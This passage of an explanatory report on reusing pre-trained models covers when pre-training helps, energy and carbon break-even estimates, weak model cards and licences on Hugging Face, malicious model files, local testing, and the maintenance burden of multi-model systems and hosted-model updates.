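Researchers can test the benefit more directly by training the same network twice, once from pre-trained weights and once from random ones, and comparing the results on the same task. Starting from pre-trained weights often helps, but the gain ranges from none to decisive.

*A Systematic Study of Behavioral Cloning for Scientific Data Annotation* (2026), which trains models to annotate data by imitating recorded examples, reports one of the clearest successes. On a new shape-matching task, a model already trained on several other tasks reached 69.5% accuracy after 1,000 training steps and 77.7% after 5,000, while the same model trained from scratch stayed at 0%. However, with 500 examples, doubling the fine-tuning from 1,000 to 2,000 steps lowered accuracy from 76.6% to 64.8%, because the model began to fit its training examples too closely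 (overfitting).

More often, pre-training adds a few percentage points. In *Pretraining and Distillation Matter More Than Architecture Family for Label-Free Single-Cell Classification* (2026), it raised one network's accuracy at classifying cell images from 88.0% to 91.4%, which removed over a quarter of the errors. A much smaller pre-trained network reached 90.0%, more than the larger network achieved when trained from scratch. The networks trained from scratch had a longer training schedule, which makes the comparison fairer.

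A more complex architecture can't always replace pre-training. *Data-efficient Performance Modeling via Pre-training* (2025) describes a model that predicts how well computer programs will perform. Replacing part of an older model with a more complex, pre-trained network improved accuracy when data were scarce. Without the pre-trained weights, the complex network did worse than the older model.

The advantage of pre-training can shrink as the amount of labelled data grows. *Benchmarking transferability of SSL pretraining to same and different modality segmentation tasks* (2026) tested networks that outline organs and tumours in medical scans. For organs, with 100 labelled cases, a network trained from scratch scored 0.82 and the pre-trained ones scored 0.85 to 0.87. For lung tumours, even with 350 labelled cases, all the pre-trained networks were still more accurate than the one trained from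 scratch. The amount of data that makes pre-training unnecessary evidently depends on the task.

The benefit of pre-training also depends on the model. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compared models for EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity. Pre-training improved the average performance of most models, but CBraMod gained little and BIOT gained nothing. CBraMod had less room to improve because it already averaged 0.73 when trained from scratch. That can't explain BIOT's lack of improvement, since it scored only 0.55. The researchers used the same training schedule with and without pre-trained weights. Networks that start from random weights usually need longer training, so the comparison may exaggerate the benefit for the models that improved.

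In *Pretraining Multiple Instance Learning Networks with Multi-Teacher Distillation* (2026), a study of microscope slides of tissue, the effect of pretraining was hard to distinguish from chance on two of the datasets. Across nine network designs on each dataset, accuracy rose in nine cases, fell in seven and stayed the same in two. The changes ranged from −1.4 to +2.4 percentage points and were often smaller than the variation between repeated runs. Networks of this type usually work on features that another pre-trained model has extracted from the slide, so even the versions trained from scratch may have benefited from reuse.

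*David vs. Goliath in Next Activity Prediction* (2026) compared fine-tuned, pre-trained language models with networks trained from scratch at predicting the next step in a business process, such as handling an insurance claim, from a log of earlier steps. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 showed no consistent advantage over networks of the same size trained from scratch, and the smallest networks trained from scratch scored higher than the much larger fine-tuned GPT-2 and Qwen-3 models. A likely reason is that process logs consist of a limited set of recurring steps, so knowledge of ordinary language helps little. Small networks trained by distillation, meaning that they learned from a fine-tuned GPT-2, mostly did slightly worse than those trained on the logs alone.

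These experiments support reuse when labelled examples are scarce and the earlier training resembles the new task. The email sorter described earlier meets the second condition because its model had already learned from text in the languages it needed. If the resemblance is doubtful, a developer can check by training a small model from scratch, which costs little compared with running an unnecessarily large model for years.

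### Energy and carbon

*Responsible AI in Business* (2026) recommends pre-trained models as a particularly effective way for companies to save development time, infrastructure costs and energy, but warns that they can make a company dependent on its suppliers. It describes the energy savings as drastic, though one direct measurement found a more modest saving. In *Label-Efficient 3D Forest Mapping* (2025), researchers trained software to pick out individual trees in three-dimensional forest data. Fine-tuning a pre-trained model used 0.46 kilowatt-hours, 21% less than the 0.58 used to train from scratch, and took nine minutes less on a machine with four graphics processors, with similar accuracy.

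The measurement excludes the energy used for pre-training. If pre-training took a hypothetical 100 kilowatt-hours, about 830 projects would each have to save 0.12 kilowatt-hours before reuse reduced total consumption. The electricity saved in one project is worth only a few cents, so developers' time matters far more to the budget.

Whether reuse reduces total carbon emissions over years of operation depends on the scale of use. *Sustainability of TSFM Deployment and Pretraining* (Luc, Lemonnier and Redko, 2026) modelled the emissions from daily forecasts for industrial equipment such as electrical transformers. ("TSFM" stands for time series foundation model, a large pre-trained model for data recorded over time.) It compared Chronos-2, a pre-trained model that can forecast without further training, with LightGBM, a much simpler method. LightGBM needs a separate model for each machine and,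 in the paper's main scenario, retraining every six months. Chronos-2 starts with the emissions from its pre-training but adds less each month than LightGBM.

| Machines | Time until Chronos-2 has lower total emissions |
|---|---|
| 5,000 | Less than 3 months |
| 1,000 | 18 months |
| 100 | 15 years |
| 10 | Not within 100 years |

With 1,000 machines, hourly forecasts would shorten the 18 months to less than one month, and weekly forecasts would extend them to 49. Changing how often LightGBM was retrained had less effect.

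These break-even times depend on an uncertain estimate of the pre-training emissions. Luc and colleagues measured one training step and multiplied it by 200,000, and they call the result a lower bound. The estimate is about 66 grams of CO2, or 1.2 kilowatt-hours on the low-carbon grid they assume. One of the processors that trained K2 would use that much electricity in three and a half hours. If the true figure were ten times higher, 1,000 machines would need 15 years to break even instead of 18 months.

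The model also attributes all of the pre-training emissions to a single company, although many can share them. For a company deciding today whether to download Chronos-2, those emissions have already happened, so only the emissions from using it matter. By the researchers' figures, a 24-hour forecast causes 0.06 milligrams of CO2 with Chronos-2 and 0.16 with LightGBM, so Chronos-2 is the better choice from the first day. But this result depends on LightGBM running 24 times, once for each hour. One LightGBM run causes about a ninth of the emissions of a Chronos-2 run, so a simple method that could forecast the whole day in one run might reverse the ranking.

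## Choosing a pre-trained model when documentation is weak

The work needed to find and test a pre-trained model depends largely on how well its publisher has documented it. If the model card doesn't name the training data, for example, a developer can't tell whether a text classifier was trained on customer emails or film reviews. In *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse*, Jiang, Synovic and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 Hugging Face users about how they choose models and what makes the choice difficult.

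The researchers ranked the hub's users by how many models they had published, then wrote to the top 50 with a PRO account (the hub's paid tier) and the top 50 without one. The 12 who took part had published between four and 2,500 models each, and nine had PRO accounts. Newcomers probably share the problems of these experienced users, and may also have others that the 12 solved long ago. For example, only one interviewee mentioned that new users struggle to see what a model is for.

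### Four stages of selection

Jiang and colleagues combined the interviewees' accounts into a process with four stages: reusability assessment, model selection, downstream evaluation and deployment.

In the reusability assessment, the developer defines the task and decides whether a pre-trained model suits it. The definition covers the inputs and outputs, acceptable response time, model size and licence. Three interviewees said they reused models because they lacked the computing power to train their own.

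To select a model, developers first look for an architecture that suits the task, then for a particular checkpoint of it. All 12 interviewees preferred to get the checkpoint from a hub, even if they had found the architecture in a research paper, because they didn't want to spend time working out scripts on GitHub. Four checked that a language model's training data suited their purpose, for example that it was in the right language. Interviewees often chose models from large companies such as Google and Meta, whose training data they expected to be clean.

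In downstream evaluation, the developer downloads a few candidate models, fine-tunes them, tests them on the actual task and compares the results. Two interviewees compared several models to get the best performance, while another would not use a "weird architecture" even if its published scores were higher.

A team may still be unable to deploy the model that compares best. One interviewee said models had grown so fast that most teams with few resources couldn't run them. Another found that most models came in formats that were hard to deploy on phones.

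A developer may have to go back to an earlier stage several times, which Jiang and colleagues consider more common with models than with libraries. Weak documentation makes this process longer. Suppose the developer of the email sorter has six candidates and needs two days to fine-tune and test each one. If the model cards show that four don't cover the right languages or are too large for the company's server, the evaluation takes four days instead of 12.

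### Popularity as a stand-in for quality

Almost all the interviewees considered a model's popularity. One said that a model with many downloads could be a good starting point, and another said that popular models are usually maintained and that popularity can indicate quality. This reasoning is sensible up to a point, because a popular model's users have probably run into its worst faults. Checking a download count also takes seconds rather than the days needed to test a model.

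Some interviewees cared less about maintenance for a model than they would have for a library, because they planned to fine-tune the model anyway. One pointed out that the publisher of a large language model had not fixed known training problems because retraining would cost too much. Complaints from many users therefore don't always lead to fixes.

Popularity also reinforces itself, because the hub lets users sort models by downloads or likes, which makes popular models easier to find. In *Learning From the Best*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied 66,909 models and found that the two rankings agree only moderately, with a rank correlation of 0.36 (1 would mean an identical order). A developer who sorts by likes will therefore get a different shortlist from one who sorts by downloads.

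Wu and colleagues compared the most popular 10% of these models with the least popular 80%. The median model card had 451 words in the group with the most downloads and 234 in the group with the fewest. Popular models also had more code examples and more links to code and research papers. The researchers then trained a classifier on 26 features, such as card length and model size, none of which measured how well a model worked. The classifier would rank a popular model above an unpopular one, as defined by downloads, about 86% of the time.

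Popularity and performance may still be related. Careful publishers may train better models and also write longer cards, and some may improve a card after a model becomes popular. Wu and colleagues didn't compare the models' accuracy, so their results can't show how much a developer gains by choosing a popular one. They also excluded every model with fewer than two likes, which removed 93% of those that had passed the earlier filters, so even their "unpopular" models had at least two likes. Popularity is a reasonable way to shortlist models, but there is little evidence for using it to make the final choice.

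### Missing details and inflated claims

Ten of the 12 interviewees told Jiang and colleagues that the hub lacked details they needed, such as a model's training data, licence or robustness. Nine said that a model's real accuracy or speed often differed from what its publisher claimed, and one called some models "over-promising". Three mentioned security and privacy risks. The other difficulties, such as being unable to find a model the interviewee knew existed, came up once each.

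With only 12 people interviewed, the exact counts mean little. The researchers also chose the interview themes in advance, which they acknowledge could have steered the answers. But the complaints about missing details and unreliable claims came from a large majority, and from people who publish models themselves.

A model may disappoint for reasons other than exaggerated claims by its publisher. Interviewees also described misleading model names, broken scripts and missing training settings. Two said they had sometimes followed the publisher's steps with the same data, and even the same hardware, without getting the published results.

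Jiang and colleagues asked interviewees about three attributes that matter more for trained models than for ordinary code. Provenance is a record of where a model came from. Reproducibility is whether others can obtain the published accuracy and speed. Portability is how easily the model can be used in another environment or for another application. The table shows the information interviewees wanted on each attribute and decisions that are hard to make without it.

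| Attribute | Information wanted | What a developer can't decide without it |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance | Training data, architecture, performance figures, training logs | Whether the model has learned from relevant examples, and whether the publisher had the right to share it |
| Reproducibility | Scripts, training settings, hardware, demonstrations | Whether a poor result comes from the developer's own set-up or from an inflated claim |
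| Portability | Speed, hardware and framework support, fine-tuning instructions, licence, running costs | Whether the model will fit the product's hardware, budget and legal terms |

Suppose the publisher of an email classifier reports 94% accuracy, but a developer measures 81% on their company's emails. To find out why, the developer needs to run the publisher's evaluation script on the publisher's test data. A result of 94% would show that the installation works and the company's emails are harder to classify, so fine-tuning might help. A result of 81% would suggest that the installation is faulty or the reported figure is wrong, and the developer could look for the cause before spending days on fine-tuning.

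### Model cards in 2025 and 2026

Even very popular models could lack documentation in August 2022, when Jiang and colleagues took a snapshot of 63,182 models. The ninth most downloaded model on the hub, a version of the language model SpanBERT with 6.9 million downloads a month, had no model card.

Model cards are now common, but many are short. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) examined 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found cards for 67% of them. The median card had 238 words, and the shortest had 11 characters. Cards for models derived from existing ones, for instance by fine-tuning, were on average about half as long as the originals. About 30% of the derived models' cards contained a phrase such as "automatically generated".

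A short card for a derived model is less of a problem if it links to a good card for the original model. But the original card can't cover the later fine-tuning, which may have changed how the model behaves on the developer's task.

Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, looked at what the documentation contains. An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a model's origins, data, licence and other properties, like a list of ingredients. The researchers ran a free tool from the security organisation OWASP on 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads. It found these details:

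| Information | Share of models |
|---|---|
| Licence | 73% |
| Training or other datasets | 39% |
| Technical limitations | 17% |
| Safety risks | 10% |
| Description with more than placeholder text | 0.2% |

The tool found no information on intended use or evaluation metrics for any of the 97,940 models. That can't be right, because *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found evaluation metrics in over 90% of the 100 model cards it assessed. The tool probably fails to recognise such information in ordinary text, and Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that its extraction method may affect which fields appear. The 17% figure for limitations may therefore also be too low.

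Even so, the two studies agree on the general pattern. *AI Transparency Atlas* found that publishers usually described a model's architecture and computing needs, but that several categories important for safety and transparency appeared in fewer than half of the cards. Developers can therefore learn how to run a model more easily than they can learn when to avoid it.

Models that people use are much better documented. Erfan and colleagues found that 39% of models with over 100 downloads named their training data in their metadata, while *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 7.1% for all models on the hub. Among models with both a linked research paper and a named dataset, 49% had information on technical limitations, compared with 7% of models with neither. A developer in a hurry could reasonably start with models that have both.

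### What a licence label is worth

If a model's licence is missing, a developer can't work out who may use the model by testing it. The share of models with a licence depends heavily on the sample. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites an earlier study of 159,000 models in which 32% specified one. In *AI Supply Chain Galaxy* (2026), about half of 908,449 models with a known parent or derivative had missing or unknown licence information. Erfan and colleagues report that 73% of models had a licence, but their figure covers only models with more than 100 downloads.

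A declared licence may also be wrong. Laufer and colleagues compared 320,065 derived models with their parents and found that the licence had changed in 15% of cases, most often towards looser terms. For example, the licence for Google's Gemma models restricts some uses and requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include the agreement. When publishers of Gemma derivatives changed the licence, they most often chose Apache 2.0 or MIT, permissive licences with no such restrictions. Someone who downloads one of these derivatives and reads only its declared licence could break Google's terms without knowing.

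The uncertainty can extend to the training data. The text model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 is labelled Apache 2.0, and Jewitt and colleagues found it in 1,656 applications on GitHub. Of the 21 training datasets its publisher lists, nine have no declared licence, so their creators keep all rights by default, and three have licences that require derivatives to keep the same terms.

Jewitt and colleagues traced 232,270 chains, each leading from a dataset through a model to an application. In 62.3% of them, at least one of the three had no declared licence. This figure is a share of chains, not models, and a model with many datasets and applications appears in many chains. MiniLM, with 21 datasets and 1,656 applications, could account for up to 34,776 chains, or 15% of the total. They also found that a few widely used datasets caused most of the cases in which a model had a definite licence but its data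 had none.

It is also unclear how far a dataset's licence binds a model trained on it. In an earlier audit, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026), Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues note that developers often rely on fair use, an exception in US copyright law that courts apply case by case. They consider the law more settled for a model included in an application, where the developer is distributing someone else's work, much as with a software library.

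The same audit examined 4,077 models labelled with permissive licences. These licences usually require anyone who redistributes the work to include the licence text and copyright notice. Only 3.2% of the models included both, compared with 74.2% of the applications on GitHub, and 95.8% of the models lacked the full licence text. A publisher who chose the MIT label is unlikely to sue someone for relying on it, so the missing text may matter less in practice than a label the publisher had no right to apply.

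Jewitt, Li and colleagues advise developers to look up the licences of a model's declared datasets before using it, and to treat a missing or conflicting licence as a risk. For a derived model, the developer should also check the parent model's licence. These checks take minutes if the publisher has named the parent model and the datasets. If the publisher hasn't, a company with a lot to lose may do better to choose another model.

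### Malicious files and trust in the hub

The three interviewees' security worries have some basis. Loading weights stored in some older file formats can run code on the user's machine. Hugging Face introduced a safer format in 2022, but according to *PickleBall* (2025), files in the older formats were still widespread and their monthly downloads were rising. *Beyond F1* (2026) notes that Hugging Face relies heavily on automatic scanning, done both by its own tools and by outside firms.

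Known malicious models are rare compared with the size of Hugging Face. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (2026) cites an earlier investigation that identified 91 malicious models. Faisal (2026) reports in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* that a security project called Malspark scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories in November 2026 and found five malicious ones. People had downloaded them 2,428 times.

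Five in 3.27 million is about 1.5 per million, but the risk over a year is higher. At least two of the five had been online for less than a week, and a scan on a single day misses everything moderators have already removed. A scanner also can't find types of attack its makers haven't anticipated. A developer can probably avoid most of the danger by choosing an established model in the safer format from a clearly identified publisher.

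In 2022, users often found it hard to establish who had published a model on Hugging Face. Jiang and colleagues found that Hugging Face had verified the identity of only 199 of 6,243 organisations (3.19%). Only 132 of the 63,182 model repositories (0.21%) contained signed commits, which carry a cryptographic signature showing who made the change. These figures are more than four years old, and the hub has grown about fiftyfold since then.

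Developers also have to trust the hub itself. In July 2026, Hugging Face confirmed that an attacker using an AI agent had targeted the company (Fadilpašić, 2026, *'This one was different from anything we had handled before'*). Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that the hub enforces its content policy unevenly, an issue that has drawn more attention since Nvidia bought the company. A team that keeps its own copy of each model it uses is less exposed to changes at the hub. Running that copy on its own servers also avoids having to send sensitive data to the hub's online service, a privacy problem one interviewee raised.

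### Remedies and their evidence

One interviewee blamed poor documentation on Hugging Face letting publishers upload models without any. The hub could make model cards compulsory, which would add cards to the third of models that lack them. But many publishers would probably fill them with standard text, as they already do for derived models. The hub might do better to require a few specific items, such as the licence, the parent model, the names of the datasets and a script that reproduces the published scores. To avoid discouraging hobbyists, it could apply the rule only to models with more than 100 downloads, which were about 3% of the total in the snapshot by Erfan and colleagues. None of these studies tested the effect of a compulsory card.

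Automatic extraction requires less from publishers. The OWASP tool produced a valid file for each of the 97,940 models, but completeness scores averaged only 54 out of 100 and none exceeded 69. Better software could recover more from the model cards, but not facts that the publisher never wrote down. It would also copy an accuracy figure whether or not it was true.

Curated catalogues are meant to make suitable models easier to find. González, Franch and Martínez-Fernández (2026), in *SEMODS*, describe a catalogue of 3,427 models for software engineering tasks, such as generating or summarising code. The researchers searched the documentation of about 1.5 million models for the names of 147 tasks. They labelled 1,346 of the results by hand and refined their instructions to a language model until its judgements closely matched the human ones. The language model then checked the rest. The researchers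 also unified the names of benchmarks and metrics, since publishers often use several names for the same test. The catalogue updates automatically every day.

Such a catalogue can save a developer hours of searching. But because it draws on model cards, it may omit a good model with a poor card, as González and colleagues acknowledge. *A Tool for Automatically Cataloguing and Selecting Pre-Trained Models and Datasets* (González, Cerezo and colleagues, 2026) presents a search tool that builds on this work and ranks models by the scores their publishers report. This makes the scores easier to compare, but no more accurate. Seven people in a focus group found the tool easy to use after a live demonstration. The developers plan a controlled experiment, which could show whether the tool helps people choose better models.

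A valid signature on a model file shows that the file comes from the holder of a particular key and that nobody has altered it since it was signed. It doesn't show that the model is accurate or safe, or that the key holder is honest.

Many people also run a quantized version of a model instead of the file the original publisher signed. A quantized version stores the weights with less precision so that the model fits on an ordinary computer. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most downloaded repositories of such models. None included enough information for an outsider to rebuild the quantized file from the original weights and check that the result matched. By comparison, outsiders can exactly rebuild over 96% of the packages in the Debian operating system.

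Better records could close much of this gap. Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild eight files from four of the repositories and succeeded with seven after supplying settings that the model cards omitted. The common file format has no field for some of these settings, so its maintainers would have to add one.

### Testing on one's own data

Even a complete and accurate model card can't show how well the model will work on a particular company's data. The publisher can report accuracy on public test sets, but has never seen the company's emails, for example, with their product names, spelling mistakes and mixture of languages. Public test sets are also weaker evidence because the model may have been trained on their questions and answers, which is much less likely with a company's private emails.

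A useful test can be small. Suppose the developer of the email sorter tests the model on 200 recent emails that staff have labelled and that were not used in fine-tuning. The model sorts 176 of them correctly, or 88%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 83% to 92% by Wilson's method. If the publisher claimed 95% accuracy, the developer can be fairly confident that the model does worse than that on the company's emails.

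Choosing between two similar models takes more data. If a second model sorts 180 of the same 200 emails correctly, it may seem better, but only the emails that exactly one model sorted correctly help to compare them. Suppose the second model got 12 of these right and the first got the other eight. If the models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about half the time. The developer could label more emails, or choose the model that is cheaper to run or has the clearer licence.

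Trying many models on the same emails also tends to make the best one look more accurate than it is. If ten models all had a true accuracy of 90% and made independent errors, the best of them would score about 93% on 200 emails by luck. The developer should therefore set some labelled emails aside, use the rest to pick a model, and then test that model once on the emails set aside.

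## The complexity that reused models add to a system

A quarter of the developers who answered the 2019 survey's questions on reuse rated added complexity as a moderate or major drawback, but the survey had no question about what had become complicated. Public software projects provide more detail because researchers can read their code, problem reports and release histories. Loading a pre-trained model may take one line of Python, but developers then have to connect it to the rest of the program, often including other models, and keep those connections working for years.

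### Systems with several models

Yasmin and colleagues examined 401 open-source projects and reported in their summary that 52.6% used more than one pre-trained model, though their detailed counts give 208 projects, or 51.9%. In 149 projects, some of the models were interchangeable. For example, a user might choose between a fast image model and a slower, more accurate one. In 92 projects, the models did different jobs, such as processing speech and processing text. At least 33 projects had both arrangements.

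Interchangeable models multiply the combinations a team has to test. A program that offers three text encoders, four image generators and two safety filters contains nine models but has 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 possible configurations. Models that run in sequence also pass on their errors. If three models are each right 95% of the time, with independent errors, and any error makes the final result wrong, the sequence is right only about 86% of the time (0.95³).

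Yasmin and colleagues identified four ways in which a reused model interacts with another model, which may itself be reused or trained from scratch. A program that generates pictures from text can contain all four:

| Interaction | Share of cases | Example in an image generator |
|---|---|---|
| Feature handoff | 42% | A text encoder turns the user's request into numbers, which the generator takes as input |
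| Feedback guidance | 45% | During training, a model called CLIP scores how well each picture matches its text, and the training adjusts the generator to raise the score |
| Evaluation | 9% | Inception-v3, an image classifier, helps developers measure how closely the generated pictures resemble real ones |
| Post-processing refinement | 4% | A safety checker blocks pictures that break the content rules |

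Suppose a developer replaces the text encoder with a newer one. The generator was trained on the old encoder's output, which is a list of numbers. If the new encoder's list has a different length, the program will probably stop with an error. If the length is the same, the program will run but may produce pictures unrelated to the request until someone retrains the generator.

Replacing the other models has milder effects. A new version of CLIP matters only the next time someone trains the generator. Replacing Inception-v3 leaves the images unchanged, but developers can no longer compare new quality scores with old ones. The safety checker is the easiest to replace because it works on finished images, although a stricter one may block harmless images. Yasmin and colleagues inspected 48 examples and similarly found that models used for evaluation or post-processing depend only loosely on the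 others, while models trained together depend strongly on each other.

A developer who reads the code for reusing models may not learn which models the program loads, because the names can come from settings or from the command line. This is a bigger difficulty than the amount of code, which came to 361 lines in two files in the median project.

The documentation often doesn't help readers understand this complexity because, as described earlier, only 85 projects (21.2%) listed all their models outside the source code. The share was 29.5% among projects with one model and 13.5% among projects with several, partly because a project with several models has to list every one to count as complete. Another 38.5% of the projects with several models listed only some of them. An incomplete list can mislead more than no list, since a reader may assume it is complete.

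### Problems that developers report

*From Release to Adoption* examined 8,373 issue reports from 31 open-source projects, of which 840 (one in ten) concerned reused models. Some reports described more than one problem, so the researchers counted 915 problems and sorted them into seven kinds:

| Kind of problem | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Using the model | 178 (19%) | The input has the wrong shape or data type |
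| Performance and output quality | 172 (19%) | An image model returns blank or distorted pictures |
| Software environment | 118 (13%) | Two libraries need conflicting versions of another library |
| Information and documentation | 115 (13%) | Users don't know how to run the program with their own model |
| Hardware and computing resources | 115 (13%) | The model needs more memory than the machine has |
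| Model files and configuration | 111 (12%) | A checkpoint file is missing |
| Requests for new functions | 106 (12%) | A user wants the program to support another model |

Several of these problems, particularly version conflicts and missing files, also occur when developers reuse ordinary libraries. Poor output is more characteristic of models and was the largest subcategory, with 106 problems.

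In Pliers, a package that extracts information from text, images and sound, a developer asked for BERT to be replaced with VADER, a lighter alternative, because BERT was slowing the program down. BERT worked, but it used more computing time than the task justified.

The counts depend heavily on which projects the researchers chose. One project supplied 239 of the 840 reports. Many of the reports about poor output came from image and video tools, so a sample of programs that classify text would probably produce a different ranking.

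The researchers also compared how long 401 closed reports about reused models and 401 other closed reports from the same 27 projects had stayed open. Reports about models took 40 days to close on average, and the others took 26. The difference was just significant (*p* = 0.047) in a one-sided test, which tests only whether reports about models take longer. A two-sided test, which also allows for shorter times, would give a *p*-value of about 0.09.

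The test compared the ranks of the closing times, so it doesn't directly support a gap of 14 days. A few very long cases raise the averages substantially. One report about a model stayed open for 1,260 days, which alone adds three days to its group's average. Reports about training and evaluating models averaged 202 days. If they made up about 5% of the sample, the same share as among all the problems, they would account for nearly ten of the 40 days.

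The time a report stays open also does not show how much work it took, since a request for a new function may wait for months while nobody works on it. The researchers suggest that model problems take longer because developers have to retrain models or change how they prepare data. This explanation is plausible for the slowest group, but hardware problems closed faster than any other kind, and problems with using a model also closed fairly quickly.

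A larger difference appears on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. In *Challenges of Using Pre-trained Models*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2024) compared 5,896 questions about pre-trained models from January 2018 to June 2023 with other questions from the same period.

| | Pre-trained models | Other topics |
|---|---|---|
| Questions without an accepted answer | 73.9% | 57.8% |
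| Median wait for an accepted answer | 851 minutes | 55 minutes |
| Average wait for an accepted answer | 15.7 days | 6.8 days |

The median wait was more than 14 hours for questions about models and under one hour for other questions. Some of this gap probably reflects a shortage of experts, since far more people could answer a question about basic Python than one about fine-tuning. Big data is a fairer comparison because it is also a specialised subject. An earlier study found that 60.5% of big data questions had no accepted answer and that the median wait was 198 minutes. Questions about models still did worse, but by a smaller margin.

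Some questions may also have lacked an accepted answer because they were new. The number of questions grew over the period and passed 2,000 in 2022, so many had been online only briefly when Tan and colleagues counted the answers. People who solve a problem also don't always return to accept an answer.

Tan and colleagues sorted 430 of the questions by hand. Prominent difficulties included fine-tuning, understanding a model's output, managing memory and writing prompts. *From Release to Adoption* compared its own categories with these and found no equivalent on Stack Overflow for requests for new functions. A user who wants an application to support another model will ask its developers rather than post on Stack Overflow, so the two studies describe different groups of people.

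### How a project's models change over time

Banyongrakkul and colleagues followed reused models through 4,988 releases of 323 open-source projects. Models changed in 14.4% of the steps from one release to the next, while libraries changed in 38.1%.

These figures make models look more stable than they may be. Version updates made up 39% of the changes to libraries, and the researchers couldn't detect such updates for models, which can reach a project without any change to its code. A fairer comparison leaves version updates out:

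| Change | Models | Libraries |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1,263 (89%) | 5,426 (62%) |
| Removal | 119 (8%) | 3,334 (38%) |
| Replacement | 44 (3%) | 50 (1%) |

Developers often add models but seldom remove them. The researchers divided the projects into release lines, each a series of releases from one branch of development. Developers had added a model in 44% of these lines and a library in 49%. They had removed a library in 35% of the lines, but a model in only 8%.

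The number of models grew in 85 of the 451 release lines (19%), and the researchers detected no change in the models in 234. Among the lines where the number grew, the median line ended with twice as many models as it had at first. For libraries, the median increase was 29%.

The growth may also be small in absolute terms, since a project that goes from one model to two has doubled. The researchers counted every place where the code loads a model, so a second file that loads the same model counts as an addition. Stanza, the second most frequently added model, appeared in only two release lines. The doubling therefore reflects how many places in the code load a model more than how many different models a project has, though each of those places still needs attention when the model changes.

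Developers also tended to add models late. Only 8% of model additions occurred in the first sixth of a release line's history, compared with 22.5% in the last sixth, whereas library additions peaked early. More models can also require more supporting software. Developers frequently added AI libraries such as Transformers and PyTorch as their use of models grew.

Developers mentioned only 37.9% of model changes in release notes, commit messages or similar records, compared with 66.7% of a sample of 420 library changes. They documented model removals least often, at 17%. Although developers documented model changes less often than library changes, they gave a reason more often, for 23% of all model changes compared with 14% for libraries.

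Poor records could help explain why models accumulate. A developer who finds an unfamiliar model in the code may not know whether anything still depends on it. Keeping it takes a little storage and testing time, but deleting it could break a function that nobody remembers. The study didn't test this explanation, and developers may also keep old models because they are still useful.

### Models that test other models

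Developers gave reasons for 328 changes to models, citing new functions for 120 and testing for 107. Banyongrakkul and colleagues call adding one model to check another "testing by proxy".

Some models, such as those that summarise articles, can produce many acceptable outputs, so a test can't simply look for the right one. Developers can instead run a second model on the same articles and compare the results. If a new model's summaries are no better than those of an older, cheaper one, the team has a reason not to switch. But two models that agree may both be wrong, since they may have learned the same mistake from similar training data.

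Comparisons of this kind explain only some of the additions. Of the 107 changes, 14 addressed a missing evaluation or benchmark. Another 52 tested how a program prepares data. In one project, developers added multilingual models to check whether their software correctly split text in nine African languages into the units a model reads. Another 35 quickly tested whether a function still worked.

Running a large model after every change to the code would be slow, so developers often test with a very small one. In the PrunaAI project, for example, developers replaced a speech-recognition model in the tests with a tiny version whose weights are random. The tiny model can't transcribe speech, but a test can still confirm that the program loads it, passes it a recording and receives output in the right format. The researchers attributed another 25 changes to a separate reason, the resources needed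 to run tests.

Most of the models added for testing are used to check the code around a model rather than the quality of its answers. Of these changes, 87 were made to test data preparation or basic functions and 14 were made for evaluation. The researchers attribute testing by proxy to uncertainty about how models behave, but that explanation fits the 14 evaluation changes better than the other 87. Some of the growth in the number of models comes from small test models that never reach users.

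### When a supplier updates or withdraws a model

A downloaded model stays the same as long as the team keeps its files. A hosted model runs on the supplier's computers and receives requests from the team's program over the internet, so the supplier can change or withdraw it while the program is in use.

For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), Lyu, Williams and colleagues interviewed 20 people from 12 organisations who build software-engineering agents, which are programs in which a language model reads a codebase, runs tools and changes the code with little human help. They conducted the interviews between February and May 2026 and then surveyed 80 builders of such agents.

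One reported effect is called "change nothing, change everything". A team's agent may behave differently after the supplier updates the model, even if the team hasn't changed its own code, prompts or tools. The agent may plan its work in another order or use different tools, and the results may be better or worse.

An agent is especially sensitive to such updates to its model because it makes many decisions in a row. Suppose an agent uses its model to generate the command that runs a program's tests. The old model returns only the command. The updated model adds a polite sentence before it, and the agent tries to run that sentence too. The command fails, so the agent looks for a nonexistent fault in the program and edits correct code. The agent does worse even though the updated model may be better at programming.

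Better models can also make earlier work unnecessary. Interviewees had written rules and fallback procedures to make up for the weaknesses of older models, and some of these later held back stronger ones. "Today's design pattern may be tomorrow's anti-pattern," one said. A team then has to spend time removing the old code.

These accounts show that updates can cause such trouble, but not how often. Fifteen of the 20 interviewees worked for large technology companies. An email sorter that requests one category at a time from a hosted model has fewer ways to fail than an agent, though an update could still change how it sorts ambiguous emails.

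A withdrawal is easier to notice than an update, because requests to the model begin to fail. Suppliers usually announce the date in advance. The team has to choose a replacement, revise its prompts, adjust the code that reads the answers and test the system again. A team that fine-tuned the hosted model can reuse its training examples but usually not the adjusted weights, because the supplier keeps them.

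Replacing a model takes more work if the system stores the model's output. Suppose a company uses a hosted model to turn a million documents into lists of numbers, so that a search program can find documents with similar meanings. A replacement model will represent meanings differently in numbers, so the search program can't sensibly compare the new lists with the old ones. The company has to process every document again before it can switch.

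Hosted models can also become temporarily unavailable. *From Release to Adoption* reports 18 problems with requests to outside suppliers. Failed authorisation was the most common, and others involved usage limits and lost connections.

A project that downloads a model still depends on others. Banyongrakkul and colleagues attribute 39 of the 328 explained changes to outside developments or to the retirement of a model or function. One project removed an older image model after it performed poorly with a newer version of the Transformers library, a problem that would have occurred even if the model files had stayed the same. Another replaced a text model because its publisher required users to accept a licence and have an account.

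### Technical debt

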